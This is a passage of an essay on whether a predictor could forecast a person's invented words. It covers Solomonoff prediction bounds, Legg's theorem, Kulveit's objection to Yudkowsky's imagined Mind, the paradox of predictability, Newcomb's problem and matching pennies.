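Here Mₜ is the probability his predictor gives to bit t, μₜ is the true probability given the earlier bits, and E is the average over everything the process might produce. The sum runs over the infinite sequence, and the formula again leaves out a constant. The factor (ln 2)/2 converts surprisal into squared error. On a choice between two options, one bit of expected extra surprisal allows a squared error of at most about 0.35.

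If K is 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. A forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 34,700. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the convergence result to any finite alphabet, such as a set of speech sounds or a fixed list of words.

If the process has no randomness, the predictor makes at most about K mistakes. Each time its best guess about a bit is wrong, it had given the right bit a probability of at most 50%, which adds at least one bit of surprisal, and its total surprisal is at most about K bits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also bounds the number of mistakes at the order of K.

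Under either limit, the predictor approaches the true probabilities, which may leave it uncertain. A fair coin has a very short program, so the predictor soon settles on 50% for heads and stays there. If the speaker's state leaves a 20% chance of "mongo", the best prediction it can reach is 20%. The theorem limits only the predictor's loss beyond what this residual uncertainty causes, and unlimited computation doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

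The theorem also assumes that a computer could calculate the true probabilities. If Aaronson's freebits exist, some choices have no objective probabilities to approach.

### How long is a description of a person?

A limit of K bits is useful only when the record is long compared with K. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents Solomonoff's result as a justification for predicting long sequences of low complexity. Four invented words are a short sequence, and the person inventing them may be very complex.

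A typical Twitter archive in Bagrow and colleagues' sample contains about 177,000 bits. Storing one bit about each synapse in a human brain would take over 500 million times as many bits.

Most of that wiring probably has no effect on which nonsense word comes next, and K includes only what is needed to get the probabilities right. But suppose the shortest adequate description of a speaker is a million bits long, about the size of a small photograph. The theorem would then allow Solomonoff's predictor to lose up to 37 bits per word over the archive's 26,800 words. That guarantee is worthless, since "mongo" had a baseline of only 15 bits.

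The predictor may do better than this, because the inequality for M(x) holds for every computable model of the speaker, including rough ones. A rule like "avoid repeating the last word" takes few bits to describe, so a predictor that has read the archive will learn it long before it could learn an exact model of the speaker. It should find any habit that takes fewer bits to describe than it saves over the record.

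Text written by other people would help too. A predictor that already knows how people in general improvise only has to learn how this speaker differs from them. Chedid writes K(μ | x) for the length of the shortest description of a process μ given information x. If x includes enough text from other people, K(μ | x) could be much smaller than K, but nobody knows how small it would be for a person's improvised words.

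When the record is short, predictions can also depend heavily on the choice of programming language. The length of a program varies with the language, and Solomonoff's method works with any language that can express all programs. Changing the language alters K by at most a constant, which hardly matters over millions of words but can matter a great deal over four. If one language makes a program 20 bits shorter than another does, that program starts with about a million times the weight. Two predictors could both satisfy all the theorems and receive the same three words, yet assign "mongo" probabilities of 20% and one in a million.

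### Legg's theorem

No computer can run Solomonoff's method, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program that does nearly as well can't be both simple and very general. He measured the complexity of a sequence of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and measured a predictor's complexity in the same way. The predictors had unlimited time, memory and data, and counted as learning a sequence if they eventually stopped making mistakes.

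For every sequence that a program can print, there is a predictor that learns it, because the predictor can contain that program. But no computable predictor learns all such sequences. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor.

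A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would also have a complexity below n, contradicting the assumption that it learns every such sequence. Giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions doesn't help, because the program that generates the defeating sequence can print whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability.

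Legg also showed how to build a predictor that learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly longer than n bits. Nearly all of its length is used to store one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that keep printing forever. The predictor runs all the programs in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then ignores the rest and follows a program that agrees with the sequence so far. No general method can calculate the stored number, for the same reason that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's sum.

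Once n is large enough, no proof in a given mathematical system can establish that a particular program is such a predictor. Legg estimates that this happens at around 1,000 bits.

This probably does not make people hard to predict, because the theorem is about learning every sequence up to a certain complexity, and a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning.

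Sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. If a program prints its nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, one small, fixed predictor will eventually learn the sequence. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit from one whose output matches the bits so far. People make up a word in about a second, so a speaker whose brain worked like a fixed program, with no noise, would not produce one of Legg's hard sequences.

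Even for that speaker, the small predictor would be of little practical use. Three words at 20 bits each make 60 bits, and running every program of up to 60 bits for long enough would take about 5 × 10³⁶ steps, or about 97 billion years on El Capitan. Those programs would almost certainly not include the right one anyway, because 60 bits are far too few to describe a person.

### Kulveit's objection

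Kulveit argued against the Mind in a comment posted the day after *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. When he tries to imagine a mind that gives his own made-up word a 20% chance, he finds himself "firmly in the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods." Such a mind would need so much data and such abundant computing power that he doesn't think we can learn anything about GPTs from it.

Kulveit compares the task with predicting a lottery. People who try to predict the winning numbers fail because it can't be done, and you learn little about them from how hard the task is. You can imagine minds that would succeed, but he says this soon takes you outside what physics allows.

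He also doubts that a smart mind with limited resources would try. If a text begins with something like "this is a list of random numbers", such a mind would put little effort into modelling what follows, especially if working backwards to the source looked likely to take a lot of computation. It would do better to put that effort into text that takes less computation to predict.

Finally, he thinks the example is a poor guide to intuition because it replaces GPT, which is moderately hard to understand, with something much harder, which he expects most people to find confusing.

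A rough calculation supports his point about effort. Suppose one token in a million is an invented word like "mongo", and a model learns to predict these words as well as the Mind does. It saves 12.7 bits on each, which lowers its average surprisal by 0.0000127 bits per token. A model that saved just a thousandth of a bit on every token would gain almost 80 times as much. So training would do very little to push a model toward becoming the Mind. But the calculation doesn't show that the Mind is impossible, because somebody could still build a predictor for this one task.

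Predicting improvised words is partly like predicting a lottery. A draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, or 23.7 bits of uncertainty. Past draws contain no useful information about the next one, so even Solomonoff's predictor, given every draw in history, would do no better than random guessing. People who make up words have habits, so the comparison applies only to the part of their choices that those habits don't determine.

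Laplace's demon could predict the lottery, at least shortly before the draw, because it knows where the balls are and how they are moving. A person studying past results lacks that evidence, and no amount of intelligence would replace it. Kulveit mentions data and computation together, but a predictor with unlimited computing power would still need the data.

### Three places to look for the missing bits

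Whether more computation helps the Mind depends on whether its record contains the missing 12.7 bits. The record is the three words, the archive and whatever the Mind knows about people in general. The table shows three speakers who choose from a known list of a million words.

| Where the missing information is | Speaker | Forecast of a bounded predictor | Forecast of an unbounded predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
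| In the record and cheap to extract | Reads out a list of nonsense words they once posted | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| In the record but infeasible to extract | Uses a generator with a secret seed and has said seven words | One in a million | Near 100% |
| Not in the record | Rolls dice for each word | One in a million | One in a million |

A bounded predictor has finite time, memory and data. Unlimited computation would improve its predictions only for the seeded speaker. An ordinary search program can already find the posted list, and the dice rolls have no pattern to find.

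Faster computers and better algorithms can make an infeasible problem easy, such as breaking encryption that was once safe. But no computer, however fast, can recover information that the record doesn't contain. Predicting the words of the speaker with the dice would require more evidence, such as footage from a camera pointed at the table.

For real speakers, some of what determines the next word is presumably obvious from the record, some may be there but hard to extract, and some is missing. Prediction requires both that the speaker's state determines the next word and that the three words contain enough information to identify that state.

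Suppose the speaker's hidden state at the start determines all four words, with no noise, and scrambles them as thoroughly as a pseudorandom generator would. At 3 bits per speech sound, the first three words carry about 65 bits. If the hidden state has s bits, there are 2ˢ possible states, and on average about 2^(s−65) wrong ones will produce the same three words. The table treats that average as the actual number and gives the probability that an unbounded predictor would assign to the correct fourth word.

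| Size of the hidden state | Wrong states that fit the three words | Forecast for "mongo" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | Almost certainly none | Over 99.99% |
| 65 bits | 1 | 50% |
| 67 bits | 4 | 20% |
| 75 bits | About 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 bits | 34 billion | 1 in 33,000 |

A forecast of 20% requires a state of about 67 bits. The unbounded predictor would give "mongo" an almost 100% chance with ten bits fewer and less than a 0.03% chance with ten bits more. A bounded predictor could not search even the 67-bit state, because trying every possibility at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per simulated speaker would take El Capitan about 8 billion years.

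The part of a brain's state that affects the next word could easily be larger than 100 bits. Hearing more words would then help identify that state, as long as the original state keeps determining them. Each additional word the length of "mongo" carries about 15 bits, so three more would usually be enough to identify a 100-bit state.

But if noise adds 15 new bits to each word, the predictor's forecasts never improve, because new noise arrives as fast as the predictor learns about the old noise. In general, the average surprisal can't fall below the amount of new randomness in each word. The predictor can average the Mind's 2.3 bits only if each word contains at most 2.3 bits of new noise. Near-perfect prediction requires less than a tenth of a bit per word.

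### Where the Mind belongs

Yudkowsky seems to have the seeded kind of problem in mind, since he calls working out who is speaking a hard inference problem and uses factoring as an example. The product of two primes determines those primes because of how multiplication works, but nobody has shown that three nonsense words and a social media history determine, or even nearly determine, a fourth word.

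The measurements so far give a rough idea of how much information can be extracted with little computing power. Habits like those in key presses could save 1.8 bits over a word like "mongo", and the archive saved language models about 2 bits per ordinary word. If both savings carried over to made-up words and didn't overlap, they would total nearly 4 bits, and the Mind would need another 9.

Better models may find more information in the record. Beyond that, the 9 bits would have to be there in a form that nobody can extract yet. This is hard to test, because a record with deeply hidden information looks the same as one without it. The brain has no obvious reason to encrypt its choices, though a complicated process can be hard to reverse even if nobody designed it to be. The evidence on spontaneous brain activity makes it at least as plausible that much of the information is absent from the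 record.

If the record contains the 9 bits but they are hard to extract, Kulveit is right that the Mind needs computation on a scale no physical computer may ever reach, though Solomonoff's predictor might still make the prediction. If the record doesn't contain them, no predictor with the evidence Yudkowsky describes can regularly reach 20%, and even an ideal one would typically assign the speaker's next word a probability of about 1 in 2,400. In that case, a far less powerful machine could do better with electrodes in the speaker's motor cortex, provided the speaker had already chosen the word.

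## When the person can respond to the prediction

Yudkowsky's Mind does not tell the speaker its prediction. If it announced "mongo" after hearing "ringa", the speaker could say "tovash" instead, and no amount of evidence or computing power would make the announcement come true. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because it seems to arise even in a world where the past determines the future.

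### Scriven's avoider

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, started from predictions that defeat themselves. An insurer refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his terrible record. The insurer doesn't announce a prediction, but the driver infers from the refusal that it expects another crash, so he drives more carefully and doesn't have one.

Scriven calls people contrapredictive if proving the predictor wrong matters more to them than which option they get. Suppose the options are worth between 3 and 6 points to someone, and proving the predictor wrong is worth another 4. Any unpredicted option is then worth at least 7 points and the predicted one at most 6, so this person will always avoid the predicted option.

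Scriven then supposes that the person has the same information as the predictor, and enough time and computing power to work out everything that follows from it. Applied to made-up words, his argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the information implies that the person will say "mongo".
2. The predictor works this out and predicts "mongo".
3. The person works out that the predictor will predict "mongo".
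4. The person says something else, so the prediction is false.

The same happens with every other word, so the predictor can't predict correctly from this information. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person can work it out. Predicting "mongo" and then switching to another word doesn't help either, because the person can also work out the switch.

The predictor can still succeed if the person is wrong about what information it has, for example because they don't know about a hidden camera. Scriven advises a predictor with secret information to save it until a lot is at stake, since acting on a forecast tends to reveal the secret.

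A simpler defence is to choose at random. With n options, the predictor then has a 1/n chance of being right. If surprising the predictor is worth u, duplicating its calculation gains the person only u/n more than choosing at random. That is half of u with two options but a millionth of u with a million made-up words, so a speaker with that many words and a good source of random numbers would have almost no reason to work out what the Mind expects.

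### Who finishes first

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in this argument. To predict what the avoider will do, the predictor has to work out the avoider's calculation, which itself involves working out what the predictor will calculate. The more one of them calculates, the more the other has to.

Suppose the predictor and the avoider each need at least one more step than the other takes. If the avoider has time for 1,000 steps and the predictor has time for 1,001, only the predictor can finish. If the avoider has time for 1,002 instead, only the avoider can finish. Either can beat the other, but they can't both finish, because each would have to take more steps than the other.

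| Who finishes the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the predictor | The forecast is right, because the avoider never learns it |
| Only the avoider | The predictor has no forecast and has to guess |
| Neither | Both have to guess |
| Both | The forecast is wrong, as Scriven says |

Scriven's argument requires the case in the last row to be possible. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows that this predictor was too slow, not that the choice was unpredictable in principle. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both the predictor and the person can finish.

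Scriven could instead give the avoider unlimited time, which would defeat any predictor with a finite limit. But then the predictor could have unlimited time too, and both might calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that an endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

They do accept that for any given predictor, some avoider could defeat it. This resembles Legg's result that every computable predictor has a sequence it always gets wrong. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor.

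A real speaker can't repeat the Mind's calculation in time. The particle filter needed about 3 million seconds of simulated speech to find one match, and the speaker has about a second. So a speaker who doesn't hear the forecast can't deliberately violate it.

### A device that reads the forecast

The calculation becomes unnecessary if the person receives the forecast. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a device with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other one.

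Write 0 for red and 1 for green, F for the forecast and L for the light. The device follows the rule

L = 1 − F

A correct forecast requires F = L, so F would have to equal 1 − F. The only solution is F = 1/2, which corresponds to neither colour.

A faster predictor does no better, because the device waits for the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, therefore deny that the paradox depends on calculating speed. They require the predictor to commit to a forecast at a fixed time before the choice, which leaves the person time to react. This works when the person receives the forecast, but Lewis and Richardson were discussing an avoider who has to calculate it unaided, so their objection to Scriven still stands.

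As with Legg's sequences, giving probabilities doesn't help the predictor, because the device can turn on the light with the lower probability. If the forecast is 70% for red, the device turns on the green light, so events with a forecast of 70% never happen. The only calibrated forecast is 50% for each colour, which is no better than random guessing.

A device with two lights can respond to a forecast in four ways.

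| Rule | Forecast of red | Forecast of green |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn on red | Right | Wrong |
| Always turn on green | Wrong | Right |
| Do what the forecast says | Right | Right |
| Do the opposite | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the last rule makes every forecast wrong. Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic when they suggest that there will generally be no correct forecast when an action depends on the forecast. Suppose a predictor can announce any of a million words, and a speaker has a fixed response to each, picked independently at random from the same million words. The chance that a particular announcement is wrong is 999,999 in a million. The chance that all of them are wrong is that number raised to the millionth power, or about 37%. So about 63% of such speakers would have at least one announcement that comes true, and a predictor that knew their responses could choose it.

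Pollsters face a similar problem when they publish a forecast that voters will react to. Scriven discusses a result by the social scientist Herbert Simon, who showed that a published forecast can sometimes come true anyway. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a poll, and loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 60% would lower the vote to 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% would lower it by 3.3 points, to the 56.7% forecast.

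Scriven replied that voters may react suddenly. For example, a candidate might have 60% support but lose 15% of all voters as soon as a forecast shows a win. Any forecast above 50% would then produce a vote of 45%, and any other forecast would produce 60%, so no published forecast could be right.

An onlooker who hears the forecast for the two lights can still predict the device perfectly by expecting the opposite. This works much less well when there are more options. Knowing that a speaker will avoid "mongo" rules out one word in a million, which removes only about 0.0000014 bits of uncertainty.

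### A forecast you would be wrong to believe

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a forecast of a person's choice can be valid for everyone except that person. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagined a scientist who writes down a description of your brain and shows it to you. If the description covers the part that regulates your metabolism, reading it makes little difference. If it covers the part that controls your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change your breathing rate. But the scientist, like the pollster, can allow for this and write a description that will be correct once you have read it.

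This no longer works for the part of the brain that stores your beliefs, as *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) explains. Suppose that part is in state B. If you come to believe "my brain is in state B", your brain is no longer in state B, because B didn't include that belief. Adding the new belief to the description doesn't help, because believing the revised description would change your brain again.

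A forecast that starts from state B assumes that you haven't read it. The scientist can be right to believe the forecast, but you would be wrong to believe it, because doing so would change the state it starts from. MacKay concluded that your choice is logically indeterminate for you, even if physics determines everything your brain does.

The scientist might still find a forecast that will come true if you believe it. According to Coghill, MacKay answered that you would be right to believe such a forecast but not wrong to disbelieve it, since disbelieving it would make it false. Coghill points out that somebody might be unable to disbelieve it. That person couldn't prove the forecast wrong, so their choice wouldn't be free by MacKay's definition.

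After MacKay's talk, an audience member, Major C. W. Hume, asked about a scientist who lies. The scientist calculates that a man will choose prunes for breakfast if the scientist tells him he will choose porridge. So the scientist privately writes down "prunes" and tells the man "porridge". MacKay replied that the man shouldn't believe what the scientist tells him, and that the private forecast would stop being valid if the scientist showed it to the man.

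This answer supports MacKay's claim about what the man should believe, but it also allows the private forecast to be right. Anyone scoring the scientist's predictions would count "prunes" as correct. Rummens and Cuypers criticise MacKay for treating a forecast as true only if it would still be true after the person heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about what a person will do is true or false beforehand.

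### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an external predictor, which is outside the universe, from an embedded one, which is part of it. In a deterministic universe with starting state U, physical laws determine both what an embedded predictor writes down (P) and what the person does (A):

P = g(U)

A = h(U)

A correct forecast also requires P = A, and the laws don't guarantee this. An external predictor has its own forecast, P\*, which isn't an event in the universe. It can work out A and set P\* equal to A, whatever the embedded predictor writes.

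So the failure of an embedded predictor doesn't mean the future is undetermined. Suppose the predictor writes "red" whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The device will then turn on the green light. Anyone who knows the set-up can work this out, including the predictor, but if the predictor writes "green" instead, the device will turn on the red light.

Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that the predictor may have the right answer stored in its memory. That memory is physical, so being part of the universe does not by itself prevent the predictor from being right. But the predictor can't reveal the answer to the device without making it false.

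Astronomers are also embedded predictors, and their calculations exert a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter. Rummens and Cuypers note that astronomers can safely ignore this pull when they predict Jupiter's orbit. A Mind that listens silently may have a similarly small effect on the speaker.

Philosophers disagree about why a perfect predictor can't give its forecast to a working device. Ismael argued in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016) that people can adopt a policy of acting against any prediction they learn about, even if the laws of nature are deterministic. Dorst describes two of Ismael's explanations. The earlier one treats the laws as a summary of everything that ever happens, including the failed forecast, so a predictor that calculated the wrong colour didn't have the correct summary.

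Ismael's later explanation is that the predictor can't have all the information it needs. If it forecasts one second ahead, light it couldn't yet have seen can reach the device from up to 300,000 kilometres away before the device acts. Dorst prefers the earlier explanation, objecting that the predictor might guess the missing facts correctly, which would bring the paradox back. The missing information also limits silent predictors, though light from that far away will rarely affect which word somebody says.

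### The comparison with the halting problem

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers compares the paradox with Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. As Dorst explains it, Turing supposed that a machine could tell whether any program will eventually stop. You could then write a program that uses the machine to predict whether it will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such machine can exist.

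Gijsbers claims that every example of the paradox arises from this kind of undecidability, where no method can always give the right answer. Rummens disagrees, because some examples remain fully decidable. The device with two lights supports his view, since two trials are enough to find out how it responds to each forecast. Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still understand a simple one.

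The comparison fits Scriven's avoider better. The predictor has to simulate an avoider who is simulating the predictor, and neither calculation may ever finish.

### Does the paradox show anything about prediction?

Syrakos (2023) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the paradox has no bearing on whether a deterministic world is predictable. In his view, it shows only that you can't predict something while acting to make your prediction false.

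One of his examples is a physics exam. You hold a pencil a metre above the ground and have to predict how many seconds after the start of a timer it will land. But you must give your answer by holding the pencil for that number of seconds before letting go. If you answer "two" by holding it for two seconds, it lands a little after two. You can use physics to predict how a pencil falls, but the exam doesn't let you report the correct answer.

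Another is a short program that prompts the user to predict whether it will print "true" or "false", then prints the opposite of what the user types. The user can read the code and know what the program will print for either answer. They can't type a correct prediction, but they can write one on paper.

Syrakos is right that these cases combine predicting with interfering. This doesn't refute Rummens and Cuypers, who also accept that the outcome is determined and that an outsider could predict it. Their result limits forecasts that affect the person, and people often want forecasts to do that, as with a doctor's warning or a published poll. Somebody who only wants to test whether a choice is predictable can seal the prediction in an envelope.

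### What a silent predictor avoids

Each way of defeating a predictor requires something different.

| What defeats the predictor | What it requires | How a silent predictor can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The device with two lights | Receiving the forecast | Withhold the forecast |
| Scriven's avoider | The predictor's information and time to repeat its calculation | Finish faster, or use information the avoider lacks |
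| MacKay's objection | A person who could read the forecast and believe it | Withhold the forecast |
| Legg's sequences | A program that can run the predictor | Use more computation than the person can |
| A random choice | A source of randomness that the predictor can't predict | Predict the source, if possible |

In the matching-pennies experiment by Maoz and colleagues, only the experimenter heard the computer's tone, so the patient did not know the prediction and could not deliberately act against it.

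A predictor that acts on its forecasts will sometimes reveal that it is making them, though. A patient who kept losing might suspect that the experimenter had help, and change strategy. Scriven also mentions somebody who smirks and says they know whether you will marry your girlfriend. You don't know what they predicted, but you may now want to prove them wrong.

### Newcomb's problem

In some decision problems, the person knows that a prediction exists but not what it is. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known one, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is usually right has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it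 expected you to take both.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice you make. If you take only the closed box, your expected winnings are

p × $1,000,000

If you take both, they are

$1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

The first amount is larger when 2p × 1,000,000 is more than 1,001,000, which means that p has to be above 0.5005, or 50.05%.

| Accuracy | Take only the closed box | Take both boxes |
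|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 70% | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Nozick's predictor is almost certainly right, but this calculation favours one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. But an overall success rate can be misleading. If 70% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always expects this will be right 70% of the time without ever putting the million in the box. Taking only the closed box would then win nothing. With these prizes, the calculation favours one box only if the million is more likely to be there for people who take one box than for people who take both, by more than 0.1 percentage points.

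The calculation belongs to evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. Causal decision theorists reply that you should consider only what your choice can bring about. The million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. If m is the probability that the closed box is full, your choice can't change m, so taking only that box is worth m × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

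People who take one box will usually leave richer if the predictor is good. Causal theorists accept this but say that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational choice. Someone who took both boxes and found $1,000 could not have won the million by leaving the open box behind, because the closed box was empty. David Lewis, who had co-written a reply to Scriven with Richardson, defended taking both boxes.

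In his lecture on free will, Aaronson suggests a different reason for taking one box. If the predictor works by running a perfect simulation of you, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. This reason doesn't apply if the predictor works without simulating you, for example by reading what you have written about the problem.

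Newcomb's player can't use the strategy of the device with two lights, because the closed box hides the forecast. If both boxes were transparent, a contrary player could take both boxes if they saw the million and only the empty box if they didn't. The predictor would be wrong either way, though in the second case the player would get nothing.

### Why this choice is easier to predict than a word

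The choice between one box and two has at most one bit of uncertainty. To go from even odds to 99% confidence, a predictor needs evidence that favours one option by a factor of 99. "Mongo" starts with a probability of about one in 33,000, so reaching 99% requires evidence that favours it by a factor of about 3 million.

Most people also choose boxes for reasons that tend to last. Somebody who accepts the causal argument today will probably accept it next week, whatever they have just heard or eaten. Many different brain states lead to the same choice, just as the husband in Dennett's example brings home a bottle of wine whichever road he takes. The person may have explained their reasoning in an old post, which would be much better evidence about their choice of boxes than about their next nonsense word.

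In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box have a reason to be predictable, since they win the million dollars only if the predictor expected their choice. A speaker making up random words is trying to be unpredictable.

Nozick anticipated that a player might toss a coin to decide, and stipulated in a footnote that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the player to randomise. The predictor then only needs to know that the player will toss a coin, not how it will land. Whether the player tosses one may depend on their character and reasons, like any other choice. A player whose plan the predictor detects wins $1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $500.

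Knowing that a speaker plans to improvise is much less useful to the Mind, because it still has to name the word.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies has no penalty for randomising. Suppose you play for $1 a round against a predictor that wins if it picks the same side as you. Using everything it knows, it gives your likelier move a probability of q and picks that side. If its probabilities are calibrated, it wins $1 with probability q and loses $1 with probability 1 − q, so its expected profit per round is

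q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

| Probability of your likelier move | Predictor's expected profit per $1 round |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 55% | $0.10 |
| 70% | $0.40 |
| 83% | $0.66 |
| 99% | $0.98 |

Aaronson's key-press program easily reached 70% accuracy. At that rate, the predictor would win an average of $40 over 100 rounds, though chance would make the actual total vary, usually between about $22 and $58.

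Choosing by a fair coin removes this advantage. If the predictor picks heads with probability r, it matches your coin with probability

r × 1/2 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = 1/2

The r cancels out, so the predictor breaks even on average whatever it does. This holds even if you know nothing about how the predictor works and it is told that you are using a coin. But you can't exploit patterns in its predictions while you choose this way. SEER, the guessing machine, used the same defence when it chose at random after two losses.

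The defence fails if the predictor can predict the coin toss. A camera and a computer that predicted it correctly 60% of the time would win 20 cents a round on average. Scriven notes that dice are predictable in principle and recommends a quantum device to anyone who wants to rule this out.

The timing of the coin toss also matters. If you toss the coin several seconds before the round and keep the result in mind, the predictor can try to read your decision from your brain, as Maoz and colleagues did with electrodes, instead of predicting the coin. An accuracy of 83% would be worth 66 cents a round, even if the toss was perfectly random. Tossing the coin after the predictor has committed to its prediction removes this risk.

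Scriven thought it fairly easy to invent a mental procedure that is no more predictable than a roulette wheel. The experiments on random digits and key presses suggest that most people can't be that unpredictable just by trying to be random, although Neuringer's students came close with training.

A speaker who wanted to hide the next word from the Mind could number about a million made-up words and toss a coin 20 times to choose one. To have a 20% chance of being right, the Mind would have to predict each toss with about 92% accuracy.
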